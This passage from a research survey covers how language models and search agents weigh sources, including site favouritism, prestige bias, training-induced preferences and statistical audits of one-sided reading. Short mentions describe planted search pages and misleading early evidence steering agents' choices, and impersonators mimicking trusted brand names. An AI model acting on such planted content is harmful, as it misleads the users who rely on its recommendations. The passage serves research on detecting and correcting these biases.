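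In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to a source's reliability itself. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named outlet had given a different figure, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The 132 outlets varied separately in popularity and reliability. The team took reliability from a score that combines several expert ratings.

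An outlet's reliability made almost no difference to how far it moved a model's answer. When two outlets made the same claim, the more reliable one moved the answer further in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The size of the change correlated only very weakly with the outlet's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were no better at favouring reliable outlets.

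Two failures contributed to this. When the team had models rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated with the expert scores at only 0.41. The models also only partly acted on their own ratings, which correlated with the changes in their answers at 0.46. Better knowledge of outlets would therefore fix only part of the problem.

The weak effects in this study seem to conflict with the strong preferences that Khan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Ashkinaze and colleagues showed the model one outlet at a time, so it compared a claim with its own earlier answer. In the other two studies, models compared two or three sources side by side, which makes differences more obvious. An agent reading a list of search results is closer to the side-by-side case, although one that opens a single page may be closer to the single-outlet case.

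Researchers are also trying to improve models' ratings of outlets. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked models questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combined the answers into a prediction for each outlet. For agents that read screenshots, a logo might have the same influence as a name. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which covered only eight outlets, reports that models that process images have also learned to treat some outlets as more credible than others, and that these judgements are sometimes miscalibrated.

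### Scientists and spiritual leaders

Models do not always trust the same speakers as people do. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) repeated an experiment in which people in 24 countries rated obscure New Age statements credited to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the statements 0.64 points more credible when they were credited to the physicist. Guan tested six models, each answering both as itself and in the role of the original participants. The spiritual leader scored higher in 10 of these 12 combinations, and the other two showed no clear difference.

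When Guan rewrote the statements with physics terms such as "entropy", 10 of 12 combinations favoured the physicist. The models seem to have matched the speaker to the vocabulary, whereas people gave the scientist more credit even for New Age prose. Neither response is plainly better, because all the statements were meaningless. Each type had only two statements, so other wording might give different results.

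Another of Guan's experiments comes close to testing experienced credibility. The models read a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave more credence to new forecasts from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave more credence to that villager's explanations of other local events when the villager cited natural causes, such as a fever spreading from goat pens, but almost no extra credence when the villager blamed spirits.

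The models could therefore use a record of accuracy when given one, although Ashkinaze and colleagues found that they made little use of their prior knowledge of outlets. This suggests that developers might help agents by showing each site's record alongside its search results. The record would have to cover the subject of the search, since a newspaper that reports election results accurately may be much less reliable on medicine.

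### Popularity and repetition in search results

A model's preference for popular sources could reinforce a search engine's ranking bias. Google tends to favour pages that many others link to, so well-known sites are already more likely to reach the agent. If the model then gives those sites extra weight because they are well known, a little-known Ghanaian site would be at a disadvantage in both the ranking and the model's judgment.

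A claim that many sites repeat also has more chances to appear in the results. If ten newspapers reprint an employers' association's press release on the minimum wage, an agent may find it several times and the government's employment figures only once. Search engines remove some of this repetition by grouping similar pages, but they may miss reworded copies, which language models make easy to produce. Schuster and colleagues tested only exact copies, however, and rewording might weaken the effect if models respond mainly to repeated wording.

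None of the experiments in this section combined repetition or popularity with search ranking. Chen, Ren and colleagues came closer when they moved planted pages up or down the results, which had no significant effect. Each search included three pages that promoted the same product, so repetition may have hidden an effect of position. The team did not compare three pages with one, which would have tested this. Researchers could vary the number of copies and their rank separately, and always include a more reliable source. If one copy at the top had as much influence as three at the bottom, an audit that only counted sources would miss much of the bias.

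Agents can also create repetition themselves, since many of their follow-up queries return mostly the same documents as the previous query. An agent may then receive the same snippet twice, word for word, much as the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment received the same table twice. Developers could filter out results that the agent has already received. This would be much simpler than retraining the model, but it would not catch a press release that ten newspapers had each reworded.

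## Experiments on how agents choose between competing sources

When an agent picks a product, a hotel or a research paper, the competing results differ in both content and source. An agent that recommends a room on Booking.com over one on Expedia may prefer the site, or it may have found a better room there. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song et al., October 2026) separated these two explanations using real search results.

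### Comparing items that meet the same requirements

The team gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. Each model wrote a query for the search provider Tavily and received up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. It could not open pages, but it could search again or select as many results as it thought suitable.

Another model then judged which of the user's requirements each result met. If a user wanted a hotel in Madrid with breakfast and a pool, the model would check each result for all three. It saw only titles and snippets, with the site names removed, and agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of its decisions. Song and colleagues compared two results only if they came from different sites and met exactly the same requirements.

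To cancel out the effect of position, the researchers showed each list in all its rotations. With three results, A, B and C, the model would see ABC, BCA and CAB in separate runs, so each result would appear once in each place. To compare A and B at the top of the list, they used the runs that began with each. If the model selected A when A came first but didn't select B when B came first, A won. If it selected both or neither, the two tied.

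A simple count of wins would flatter any site that mostly competed with unpopular ones. The team therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating players who have faced different opponents. It estimates a rating β for each site, with 0 for the average site. If we write *w* for e^β, the chances that a site wins, loses or ties against the average site are in the ratio *w* : 1 : ν√*w*, where ν reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

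τ = (*w* − 1) / (*w* + 1 + ν√*w*).

For example, suppose *w* is 4 and ν is 2.5 (both invented numbers). The ratio is then 4 : 1 : 5, so the site wins 40% of its comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest. Its score is +0.30, meaning the model selects its items 30 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from the average site.

### Favoured and avoided sites

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others for all three kinds of request. The table gives the range of scores across the 12 models, in percentage points, for some of the most common sites.

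| Site | Request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly agreed on which sites to favour or avoid. The team looked closely at the four most common sites for each kind of request, 12 in all. Amazon and eBay were the only ones that some models favoured and another, GPT-5.4 nano, avoided.

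In product searches, most models avoided six of the 20 most common sites, and five of them were social platforms (YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram). Avoiding social platforms seems reasonable, because a video about a jacket can mention every feature the user asked for without offering the jacket for sale. This doesn't explain the hotel results as easily. Ten models significantly favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, although both sites sell rooms.

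Models also adjust their source preferences to the subject. Khan and colleagues showed models two paraphrases of the same research paper, credited to different journals or conferences. The models chose the version credited to *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. A source preference can therefore include a sensible judgement about expertise, and an auditor who measured it on one subject could be wrong about another.

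### Worse items from favoured sites

A model's preference between equally suitable items may do the user little harm, so Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one item met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
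| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

Avoided sites accounted for more of these errors than favoured ones. When shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose a worse item from a neutral site over a better one from an avoided site 78% of the time, but chose a worse item from a favoured site over a better one from a neutral site only 30% of the time. Most models showed the same pattern for all three kinds of request.

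The 68% figure probably overstates the harm to users. The judge relied on snippets, so a "worse" item may have met a requirement that its snippet left out. The team also used the same runs to classify the sites and count the errors, so an item that was attractive for a reason the judge missed could both raise its site's score and beat a supposedly better item.

### Changing only the name

To measure how much a site's name mattered, the researchers hid the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, and finally the names. Restoring both raised the average score of favoured sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models tested, restoring the addresses alone produced over 80% of the change.

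These effects are much smaller than the median scores for the most common sites, which were +15 for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of sites, but it suggests that much of the preference did not depend on the visible name. Differences in the items themselves probably explain some of this remaining preference. A model might also recognise a site from the way its listings are written.

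In a stricter test, the model had to choose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. The researchers then swapped the addresses without changing the text and showed each version in both orders. The table shows how much an item's selection rate rose when it carried the favoured site's address instead of the avoided site's.

| Request | Smallest effect (points) | Median model | Largest effect |
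|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Hotels | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

All 36 differences were positive, though three of those for hotels could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the address itself influences the choice. The effects are larger than in the full lists partly because the model had to pick exactly one of two similar items, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. In ordinary searches, it could select both.

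Whether a model recognises a source can depend on how the source is identified. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. They warn that impersonators could exploit such gaps by choosing names that resemble a trusted brand.

### Prestige and research papers

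In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested how signs of a paper's prestige, including its authors' records and the journal or conference that published it (its venue), affect what models recommend. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten papers, and asked which paper best addressed the question. The models saw titles, abstracts and details of each paper's authors, venue and citations, but did not run any searches.

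The team then swapped the details between prestigious and obscure papers without changing any title or abstract. The models changed their recommendation in 39.2% of cases, with rates from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the models ran on their providers' default settings, which usually include some randomness.

The distribution of the recommendations is better evidence. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the lists. They received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Randomness should affect both versions alike, so it cannot explain the drop.

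Adding prestige had much less effect than removing it. When the researchers gave middling papers elite details and left the others unchanged, the models recommended the altered papers in 27.1% of cases, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence, about 35% of the total weight, while the authors' institutions had 3%. Jinadu and colleagues treat attention to the venue as a bias because they asked only which paper best addressed the question, and the venue does not change that. This classification is debatable, because a good journal's review process is some evidence that the results are sound, which a model cannot check from an abstract. A user choosing a paper to rely on might well want the model to consider the venue.

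### How training can create a source preference

A model could learn to favour a site because the site's items were better in the model's training data. In the search results that Song and colleagues collected, favoured sites tended to have better items. Among the 20 most common sites for each model, the correlation between a site's preference score and the average share of requirements its items met was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. These correlations do not show what the models had seen in training, so the team ran a training experiment.

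One experiment used three small models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, and pairs of invented sites with names such as Kelto and Varnis. The models learned from 5,000 pairs of real products. In each pair, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses. The better response was always to select the product that met the extra requirement, whatever site name it carried.

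The three versions of the training data differed only in how names were assigned to products. Kelto's name appeared on the better product in 80% of pairs in one version, 50% in another, and 20% in the third. In the 80% version, a model that ignored the products and always selected Kelto would have been right 4,000 times out of 5,000.

The researchers then tested the models on products that met the same requirements, showing each product under both names and in both positions. They also repeated the training with Amazon in place of the invented site and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as its competitor. The table gives the range of results across the three models and, for Amazon, across the three competitors too.

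| Share of training pairs in which the site had the better product | Invented site selected | Amazon selected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models thus learned to prefer a source from a pattern in the data, although nobody had rewarded them for choosing a site. Relying on the site's name was sensible during training, when it usually indicated the better product, but became a bias in the test, where the names were unrelated to quality. Balanced pairs removed nearly all of the models' existing preference for Amazon, so developers may be able to correct a preference once they have identified it.

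The experiment shows that training can create a source preference, but not that the preferences of commercial models arose this way. It used small models, one training method and a choice between two products. The balanced training might also have less effect in a full search or on sites that were not in the training pairs.

Khan and colleagues found indirect evidence that later training affects which sources a model prefers. Two models built on the same version of Llama, one by Meta and one by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences. Yet models from different companies often rank sources alike, which could be because they were trained on much of the same web text, so both stages of training may contribute. If developers also train new models on the selections of older agents, favoured sites will appear in the data as the right choice more often than their quality justifies, and the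 preference could grow.

The researchers deliberately removed rank as a cue by presenting every training pair in both orders, so neither site appeared above the other more often. The models learned to associate a site's name with quality, so the experiment also does not show that a search engine's ranking can teach a model to prefer a site.

### When a result leaves out the price

An agent can also use what its model has learned about a site to fill a gap in the search results. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither of two listings gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one, reasoning that Walmart's prices were more likely to be low enough.

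To test this, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. They then added the same acceptable price to both products. In two other tests, they left the price out and told the model either that the web address had no relation to the price or that the avoided retailer was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured site's product in each test.

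| Model | Price missing, no instruction | Same price added | Told that address and price are unrelated | Told that the avoided retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

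Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, so the models had been relying partly on assumptions about the retailers. The reduction was large for Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu but small for the others. Even after the most effective change, each model still chose the favoured site's product more than half the time. The products themselves could account for part of this remaining preference, because each product stayed with its own site in this test.

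Supplying missing facts seems the least risky way to reduce a source preference because it gives the agent better evidence without restricting what it can consider. An agent could look for a missing price itself by opening both listings. The agents in this study could not open pages, so they may have relied on site names more than many agents do.

### Why some instructions fail

In the earlier test with news articles, telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect. Telling them that a web address has no relation to price failed in much the same way. Both instructions told models to disregard something without giving them anything to use instead.

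The instructions that worked gave the models another basis for choosing. Khan and colleagues had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When they told it to prioritise delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Most of these sellers were little known, so the model probably had no strong preference to overcome. Telling models that the avoided retailer was cheap similarly replaced one assumption with another. The two teams' results are therefore compatible.

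That last instruction would be hard to use. The developer would need to know which sites the model avoids, and the instruction's claim that those sites are cheap could be false. A false claim might mislead the agent when the site it favours has the lowest price.

The results for research papers complicate this explanation. Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction to judge papers only on their technical contribution, and a strong one to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract.

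| Instruction | Recommendations that changed when details were swapped | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

Both instructions told the models what to use instead, but only the strong one clearly helped. With the mild one, the share of changed recommendations rose by an average of 3.9 points across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rise is statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them. It may have occurred because the mild instruction told the models to ignore fame, institutions, h-indexes and citations but did not mention the venue, which had the most influence in the pilot. Developers would need to test the exact wording on the model they plan to use.

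The table also shows that a model's explanation is a poor check on whether an instruction worked. Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige fell by about three-quarters, while changed recommendations fell by less than a third. A developer who read only the explanations would overestimate the instruction's effect.

Developers could also hide web addresses from the agent. This would weaken its source preferences, but it could no longer tell a state election office from a partisan site that imitates a local newspaper unless the text revealed the source.

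### Whether training with a search engine passes on its ranking

Many developers train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question several times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version in which an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, regardless of which sites the agent used.

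This reward could still teach an agent to prefer the sources that a search engine ranks highly. An agent that mostly opens the top result will earn most of its rewards from the sites ranked first. If another site's pages are equally good but ranked lower, the agent will rarely open them and so will rarely earn a reward from them. The higher-ranked site's name would then be correlated with success, much as Kelto's name was correlated with the better product. There seems to be no published experiment that tests this.

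Experiments show that the search engine used in training affects how an agent searches. Jin and colleagues found that agents trained with an engine that returned random text learned to avoid searching. Those trained with a simple keyword search learned to search often but less efficiently. A stronger engine, based on dense retrieval, made training more stable. The trained agents generally performed well when the team switched engines afterwards.

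Gaps in the documents available during training matter too. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, including 831 on every attempt. The training method learns only from differences between attempts at the same question, so it could reward lucky guesses or answers from memory on the 866 questions the agent answered correctly only some of the time.

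Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six percentage points, more than the differences between the training methods the team compared. When the team instead removed the questions that lacked documents, the choice of collection changed accuracy by about a point or less. Coverage bias during training can therefore leave an agent worse at finding answers later, even when it searches a complete collection.

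All of these results concern accuracy and search habits, not which sites the agents favour. Zhao and colleagues also trained their agents on Wikipedia alone, so the agents had no competing sites to choose between. *SAGE* (2026) did the same, and its agents went on to do well with Google Search. This suggests that search skills carry over to a new engine, but it doesn't show which sites the agents favour, because two agents can reach the same correct answers through very different sites.

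A direct test could combine this kind of training with the invented sites. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions and the same pages, divided between Kelto and Varnis so that the two sites were equal in quality. One copy's search engine would rank Kelto's pages higher, and the other's would rank Varnis's higher. Both copies would then choose from new lists in every rotation, with the names swapped between items. If each copy favoured the site that its own engine had ranked higher, the copies would have learned a source preference from the ranking. If both chose whichever item came first, they would have learned to prefer that position, and the site they favoured would change with the search results.

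## Statistical tests of whether an agent's reading was one-sided

A report can mislead even when every citation is accurate. Suppose an agent reads three studies on the minimum wage, all of which find job losses, and summarises them faithfully. A reader who checks the citations will find no mistake, but will not learn that the agent could have read seven other studies, four of which found no losses.

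Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that fact-checkers that only compare a claim with its cited source overlook claims without citations and fail to detect sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They checked claims from AI research reports against the wider literature and found that 27.0% lacked support, not counting errors they had planted. The sample favoured important and risky claims, so the rate for all claims is probably lower.

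The balance of an agent's answer doesn't show whether its reading was one-sided either. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of such questions and Copilot's to 94.8%. Those agents may have read one-sided evidence, or read balanced evidence and summarised it badly. On some questions, nearly all the evidence may point one way. To test the reading itself, an auditor has to compare the documents an agent opened with those it could have opened.

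Three papers give good reasons to expect a difference. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Before Committing* that research agents often follow one early direction before comparing alternatives, and that later searches tend to reinforce it. About 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, went wrong at this exploration stage, compared with about 6% on the GAIA benchmark, so the problem depends heavily on the task. In *DeepRewind* (2026), planting misleading evidence at the start of a search worsened a GPT-4o research agent's results, especially when the evidence contradicted what the agent would otherwise find. Agents may also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

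### The pool average and ranking sensitivity

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure one-sided reading. Before the search, the auditor fixes a candidate pool, the set of documents the agent could have read on the question. Each document gets a score between −1 and +1 for the direction of its evidence. The pool average is the mean score of all the documents, and the average over documents read is the mean score of those the agent opened.

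Suppose the pool contains ten minimum-wage studies. Six find job losses and score +1, and four find none and score −1. The pool average is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, a slight lean towards job losses. The agent opens only the first three results.

| Order of results | Average over documents read | Error against the pool average |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that find losses first | +1 | 0.8 |
| Studies that find no losses first | −1 | 1.2 |

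Ranking sensitivity is the absolute difference between the estimates under the two orders. Here it is 2, the largest value possible. Ranking sensitivity measures the evidence the agent reads, whereas the experiments with reordered results mostly measured its final answer or choice.

Xiao and colleagues report both ranking sensitivity and error because an auditor can have low sensitivity and still be inaccurate. For example, an auditor who ignored the agent and always answered 0.9 would have a ranking sensitivity of zero but an error of 0.7.

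### Correcting for the chance of selection

An auditor can correct for a skew in what an agent read by giving more weight to the documents that the agent was unlikely to open. Pollsters can make the same kind of correction. If a poll reaches young people half as often as everyone else, the pollster can count each young respondent twice.

With the same ten studies, an agent might open only one, choosing each of the top three, which all score +1, with probability 0.3 and each of the other seven with probability 1/70. Over many runs, the uncorrected average score would be 0.89. The correction divides the opened study's score by the number of studies times the probability of opening that study.

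| Document opened | Probability | Corrected estimate | Probability × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the top three (+1) | 63/70 | 1/(10 × 0.3) = 0.33 | 0.30 |
| One of the other three that score +1 | 3/70 | 1/(10 × 1/70) = 7 | 0.30 |
| One of the four that score −1 | 4/70 | −1/(10 × 1/70) = −7 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.20 |

The corrected estimates average exactly 0.2, but two of the three possible values are far outside the scale. Weighting removes the systematic lean, but the average size of the error is 0.82 both before and after the correction. The agent would need about 120 independent draws to bring the standard deviation of the corrected average down to 0.2, which makes no sense for a pool of ten.

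Xiao and colleagues reduce this instability with a prediction. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool from features already available. The correction then applies only to the model's errors on the documents the agent opens:

raw estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* *p*ₜ *s*ₜ).

Here *m̄* is the average prediction for the pool, *N* is the number of documents and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. *Y*ₜ and *m*ₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document opened in round *t*. *p*ₜ is the probability of selecting that document, and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search reaches round *t*. Including *s*ₜ corrects for agents that tend to stop after certain findings. If the probabilities are right and every document has some chance of selection, the raw estimate equals the pool average in expectation, even when the predictions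 are poor.

The last step shrinks the raw estimate towards the prediction:

final estimate = *m̄* + λ(raw estimate − *m̄*), limited to the range from −1 to +1.

The auditor keeps the whole correction when λ = 1 and ignores what the agent read when λ = 0. Suppose the model predicts 0 for all ten studies and λ is 0.1. The three possible estimates become 0.03, 0.7 and −0.7. They average 0.02, so the estimate is biased again, but the average error falls from 0.82 to 0.22. However, an auditor who always answered 0 would have an error of 0.20, so an improvement from this method may come mostly from the prediction.

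### How well the correction worked

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two language models wrote the search queries, and each search selected four documents. The team ran every question with the evidence in its original order, with supporting evidence first, and with opposing evidence first.

In another test, the team connected a public agent, Open Deep Research, to documents from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of evidence for and against debatable claims. They replaced the agent's search tool but left its planning, query writing and final synthesis unchanged. Two further tests used the same 36 claims with longer searches. The table compares the average over the documents the agent read with the corrected estimate.

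| Test | Documents read | Average error | Ranking sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews | 4 | 0.174 → 0.158 | 0.245 → 0.148 |
| Public research agent | 2 | 0.573 → 0.229 | 0.585 → 0.075 |
| Debatable claims, shorter searches | up to 5 | 0.473 → 0.425 | 1.065 → 0.897 |
| Debatable claims, longer searches | up to 10 | 0.411 → 0.310 | 0.957 → 0.161 |

On the medical questions, error fell by 9.2% and ranking sensitivity by 39.4%. For the public agent, they fell by 60.1% and 87.2%. Sensitivity is not strictly comparable between rows because, for the longest searches, the team averaged repeated runs before comparing the two orders. Comparing them run by run would have given the corrected estimate a sensitivity of 0.29 instead of 0.161.

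Nearly all of the public agent's large gain in accuracy was available without looking at what the agent read. The prediction alone had an error of 0.240, which accounts for about 97% of the improvement, and it had no ranking sensitivity because it does not depend on the search. The medical result is smaller but better evidence for the method. There, the prediction alone had an error of 0.257 and the unshrunk correction 0.189, both worse than the plain average of the documents read, and only the combination of the two did better than that average.

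In the longest searches, a simpler method was more accurate than the full correction. Xiao and colleagues moved the plain average three-quarters of the way towards the mean from a separate set of questions, which gave an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for the full correction. But the simpler method was more sensitive to ranking (0.239 against 0.161). The full correction also put the evidence in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) 52.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the plain average.

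The selection probabilities seem to make the estimate less sensitive to ranking but no more accurate. When the team replaced them with equal probabilities in the longest searches, ranking sensitivity rose from 0.161 to 0.435, while the error barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.307.

A broader comparison with simple shrinkage, across 28 settings, gave similar results. When the team adjusted the two methods to have equal error, the full correction was detectably less sensitive in 10 settings and more sensitive in none. When the team equalised sensitivity instead, the full correction had a larger error in 10 settings and a smaller one in 3. An auditor who mainly wants an accurate pool average might therefore do as well with simple shrinkage.

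### Measuring the effect of a search policy

An auditor may also want to know how much a search policy, meaning the rules for ranking, selecting and stopping, changed what the agent read. Xiao and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate cannot provide this. If an estimator equals the pool average in expectation under every policy, then for any two policies *g* and *h*,

E[estimate(*g*) − estimate(*h*)] = pool average − pool average = 0.

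When three of the ten studies that find losses were ranked at the top, the agent's uncorrected average over many runs was 0.89. If three studies that find no losses take those places, and the probabilities by rank stay the same, the average becomes −0.83. The change in ranking moves the uncorrected average by 1.71 points, but the corrected average is 0.2 in both cases. An auditor who compared two search providers using corrected estimates could therefore wrongly conclude that they had shown the agent much the same evidence.

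To measure the effect of a policy, researchers have to change the policy and compare the uncorrected averages. Xiao and colleagues changed two parts of the policy. They either let the agent select documents or drew them at random, and they either ran searches for ten rounds or let the agent decide when to stop. The next table shows the calculation with invented averages.

| | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
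|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Agent's selection | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The selection effect is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the stopping effect is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. Together they would raise the average to 0.55, but the agent's full policy gives 0.65. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction, which could arise if the agent picks agreeable studies first and then stops before reaching the others.

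The team ran all four combinations three times on 200 medical questions with each of two models, for 4,800 searches in total. Agents that could choose when to stop did so after about five rounds. To check whether each question's effects were consistent across the three runs, the team calculated the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when the differences between questions are mostly noise and 1 when the effects repeat exactly. The correlation was about 0.68 for the effects of selection and 0.10 for those of stopping.

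Selection therefore changed the evidence in a fairly consistent way for a given question, while most of the measured stopping effect was noise. This doesn't show that stopping is harmless, because the stopping effect compares searches with random selection, where reading five more documents should not shift the average much. Early stopping could matter more when the agent picks the documents itself, but that difference is part of the interaction between selection and stopping. The correlations also don't show how large the effects were.

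As the proof suggests, differences between corrected estimates predicted the measured selection effects poorly. The rank correlations were 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models, and close to zero when the team replayed the same queries in each condition. The method's shrinkage may explain why any correlation remained, since the proof covers only estimators that are right on average.

### Testing the assumptions

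The method assumes that the auditor knows the candidate pool. The medical pools held about 16 studies each, taken from systematic reviews. Nobody has such a list for most questions people ask an agent. If an auditor builds the pool with the agent's own search engine, the pool will share that engine's coverage bias. The agent's reading could then match the pool average exactly even if both omitted every study published in Spanish.

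The auditor also needs to know the probability that each document was selected. In the experiments, a controller program drew documents at random and recorded the exact probabilities. *Active Testing* (2021) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) use a similar method to estimate a machine-learning model's average error from a few test items, but there the tester chooses the items and can set the probabilities. A commercial agent chooses its own pages, and even if the company shares the agent's logs, they may not contain the probabilities.

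An auditor could estimate the probability that the agent opens each document from visible ranking features. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, such estimates worked about as well as the exact values. The auditor could also run the agent many times and count what it opens, but this works badly for rarely opened documents, which matter most to the correction. In the example with ten studies, a document with a 1/70 chance of being opened would stay unopened through 100 runs nearly a quarter of the time.

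Giving every document equal weight is harder to defend. Each medical score is the probability that a study reported a significant increase minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. Averaging these scores comes close to counting studies by statistical significance. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, calls such counting "unacceptable". If a large and a small study find the same benefit, only the large one may reach significance, and the small one then counts as showing no benefit. The count also ignores the size of the effects and of the studies.

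Weighting the studies can reverse the conclusion. If the four minimum-wage studies that find no losses are large and each is given three times the weight of the others, the pool average changes from 0.2 to (6 − 12)/18 = −0.33. Under Xiao and colleagues' framework, the auditor can weight studies by quality or give duplicates less weight, as long as the weights are fixed in advance.

Finally, some documents may be out of the agent's reach. No correction can recover their scores, so the method gives an interval instead. If a fraction ρ of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents average *r*, the pool average must lie between

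(1 − ρ)*r* − ρ and (1 − ρ)*r* + ρ.

Suppose two of the ten studies are behind a paywall and the other eight average 0.25. The pool average then lies between 0 and 0.4. If the agent can open only the top three, and all three score +1, the pool average could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1, so even the direction of the evidence is unknown.

In a simulation where only 3.6% of documents were reachable on average, the interval contained the true value in all 16,000 cases. This is unsurprising, because the average interval covered about 96% of the scale. Real gaps in access can also be large. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested five AI tools against a review of 102 articles, and without university subscriptions, none found more than half of them. If the missing half were all unreachable, the interval would cover half the scale. The tools also found recent articles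 more often than older ones, so the average of the articles they could reach might differ systematically from the average of the rest.

### Comparing agents with systematic reviews

Researchers can compare an agent's conclusion with that of experts who have searched the literature thoroughly, instead of scoring what the agent read. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did this with Cochrane reviews, which collect and appraise the studies on a medical question. They tested eight models and research agents on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

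The team split each conclusion into separate facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the agent covers. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

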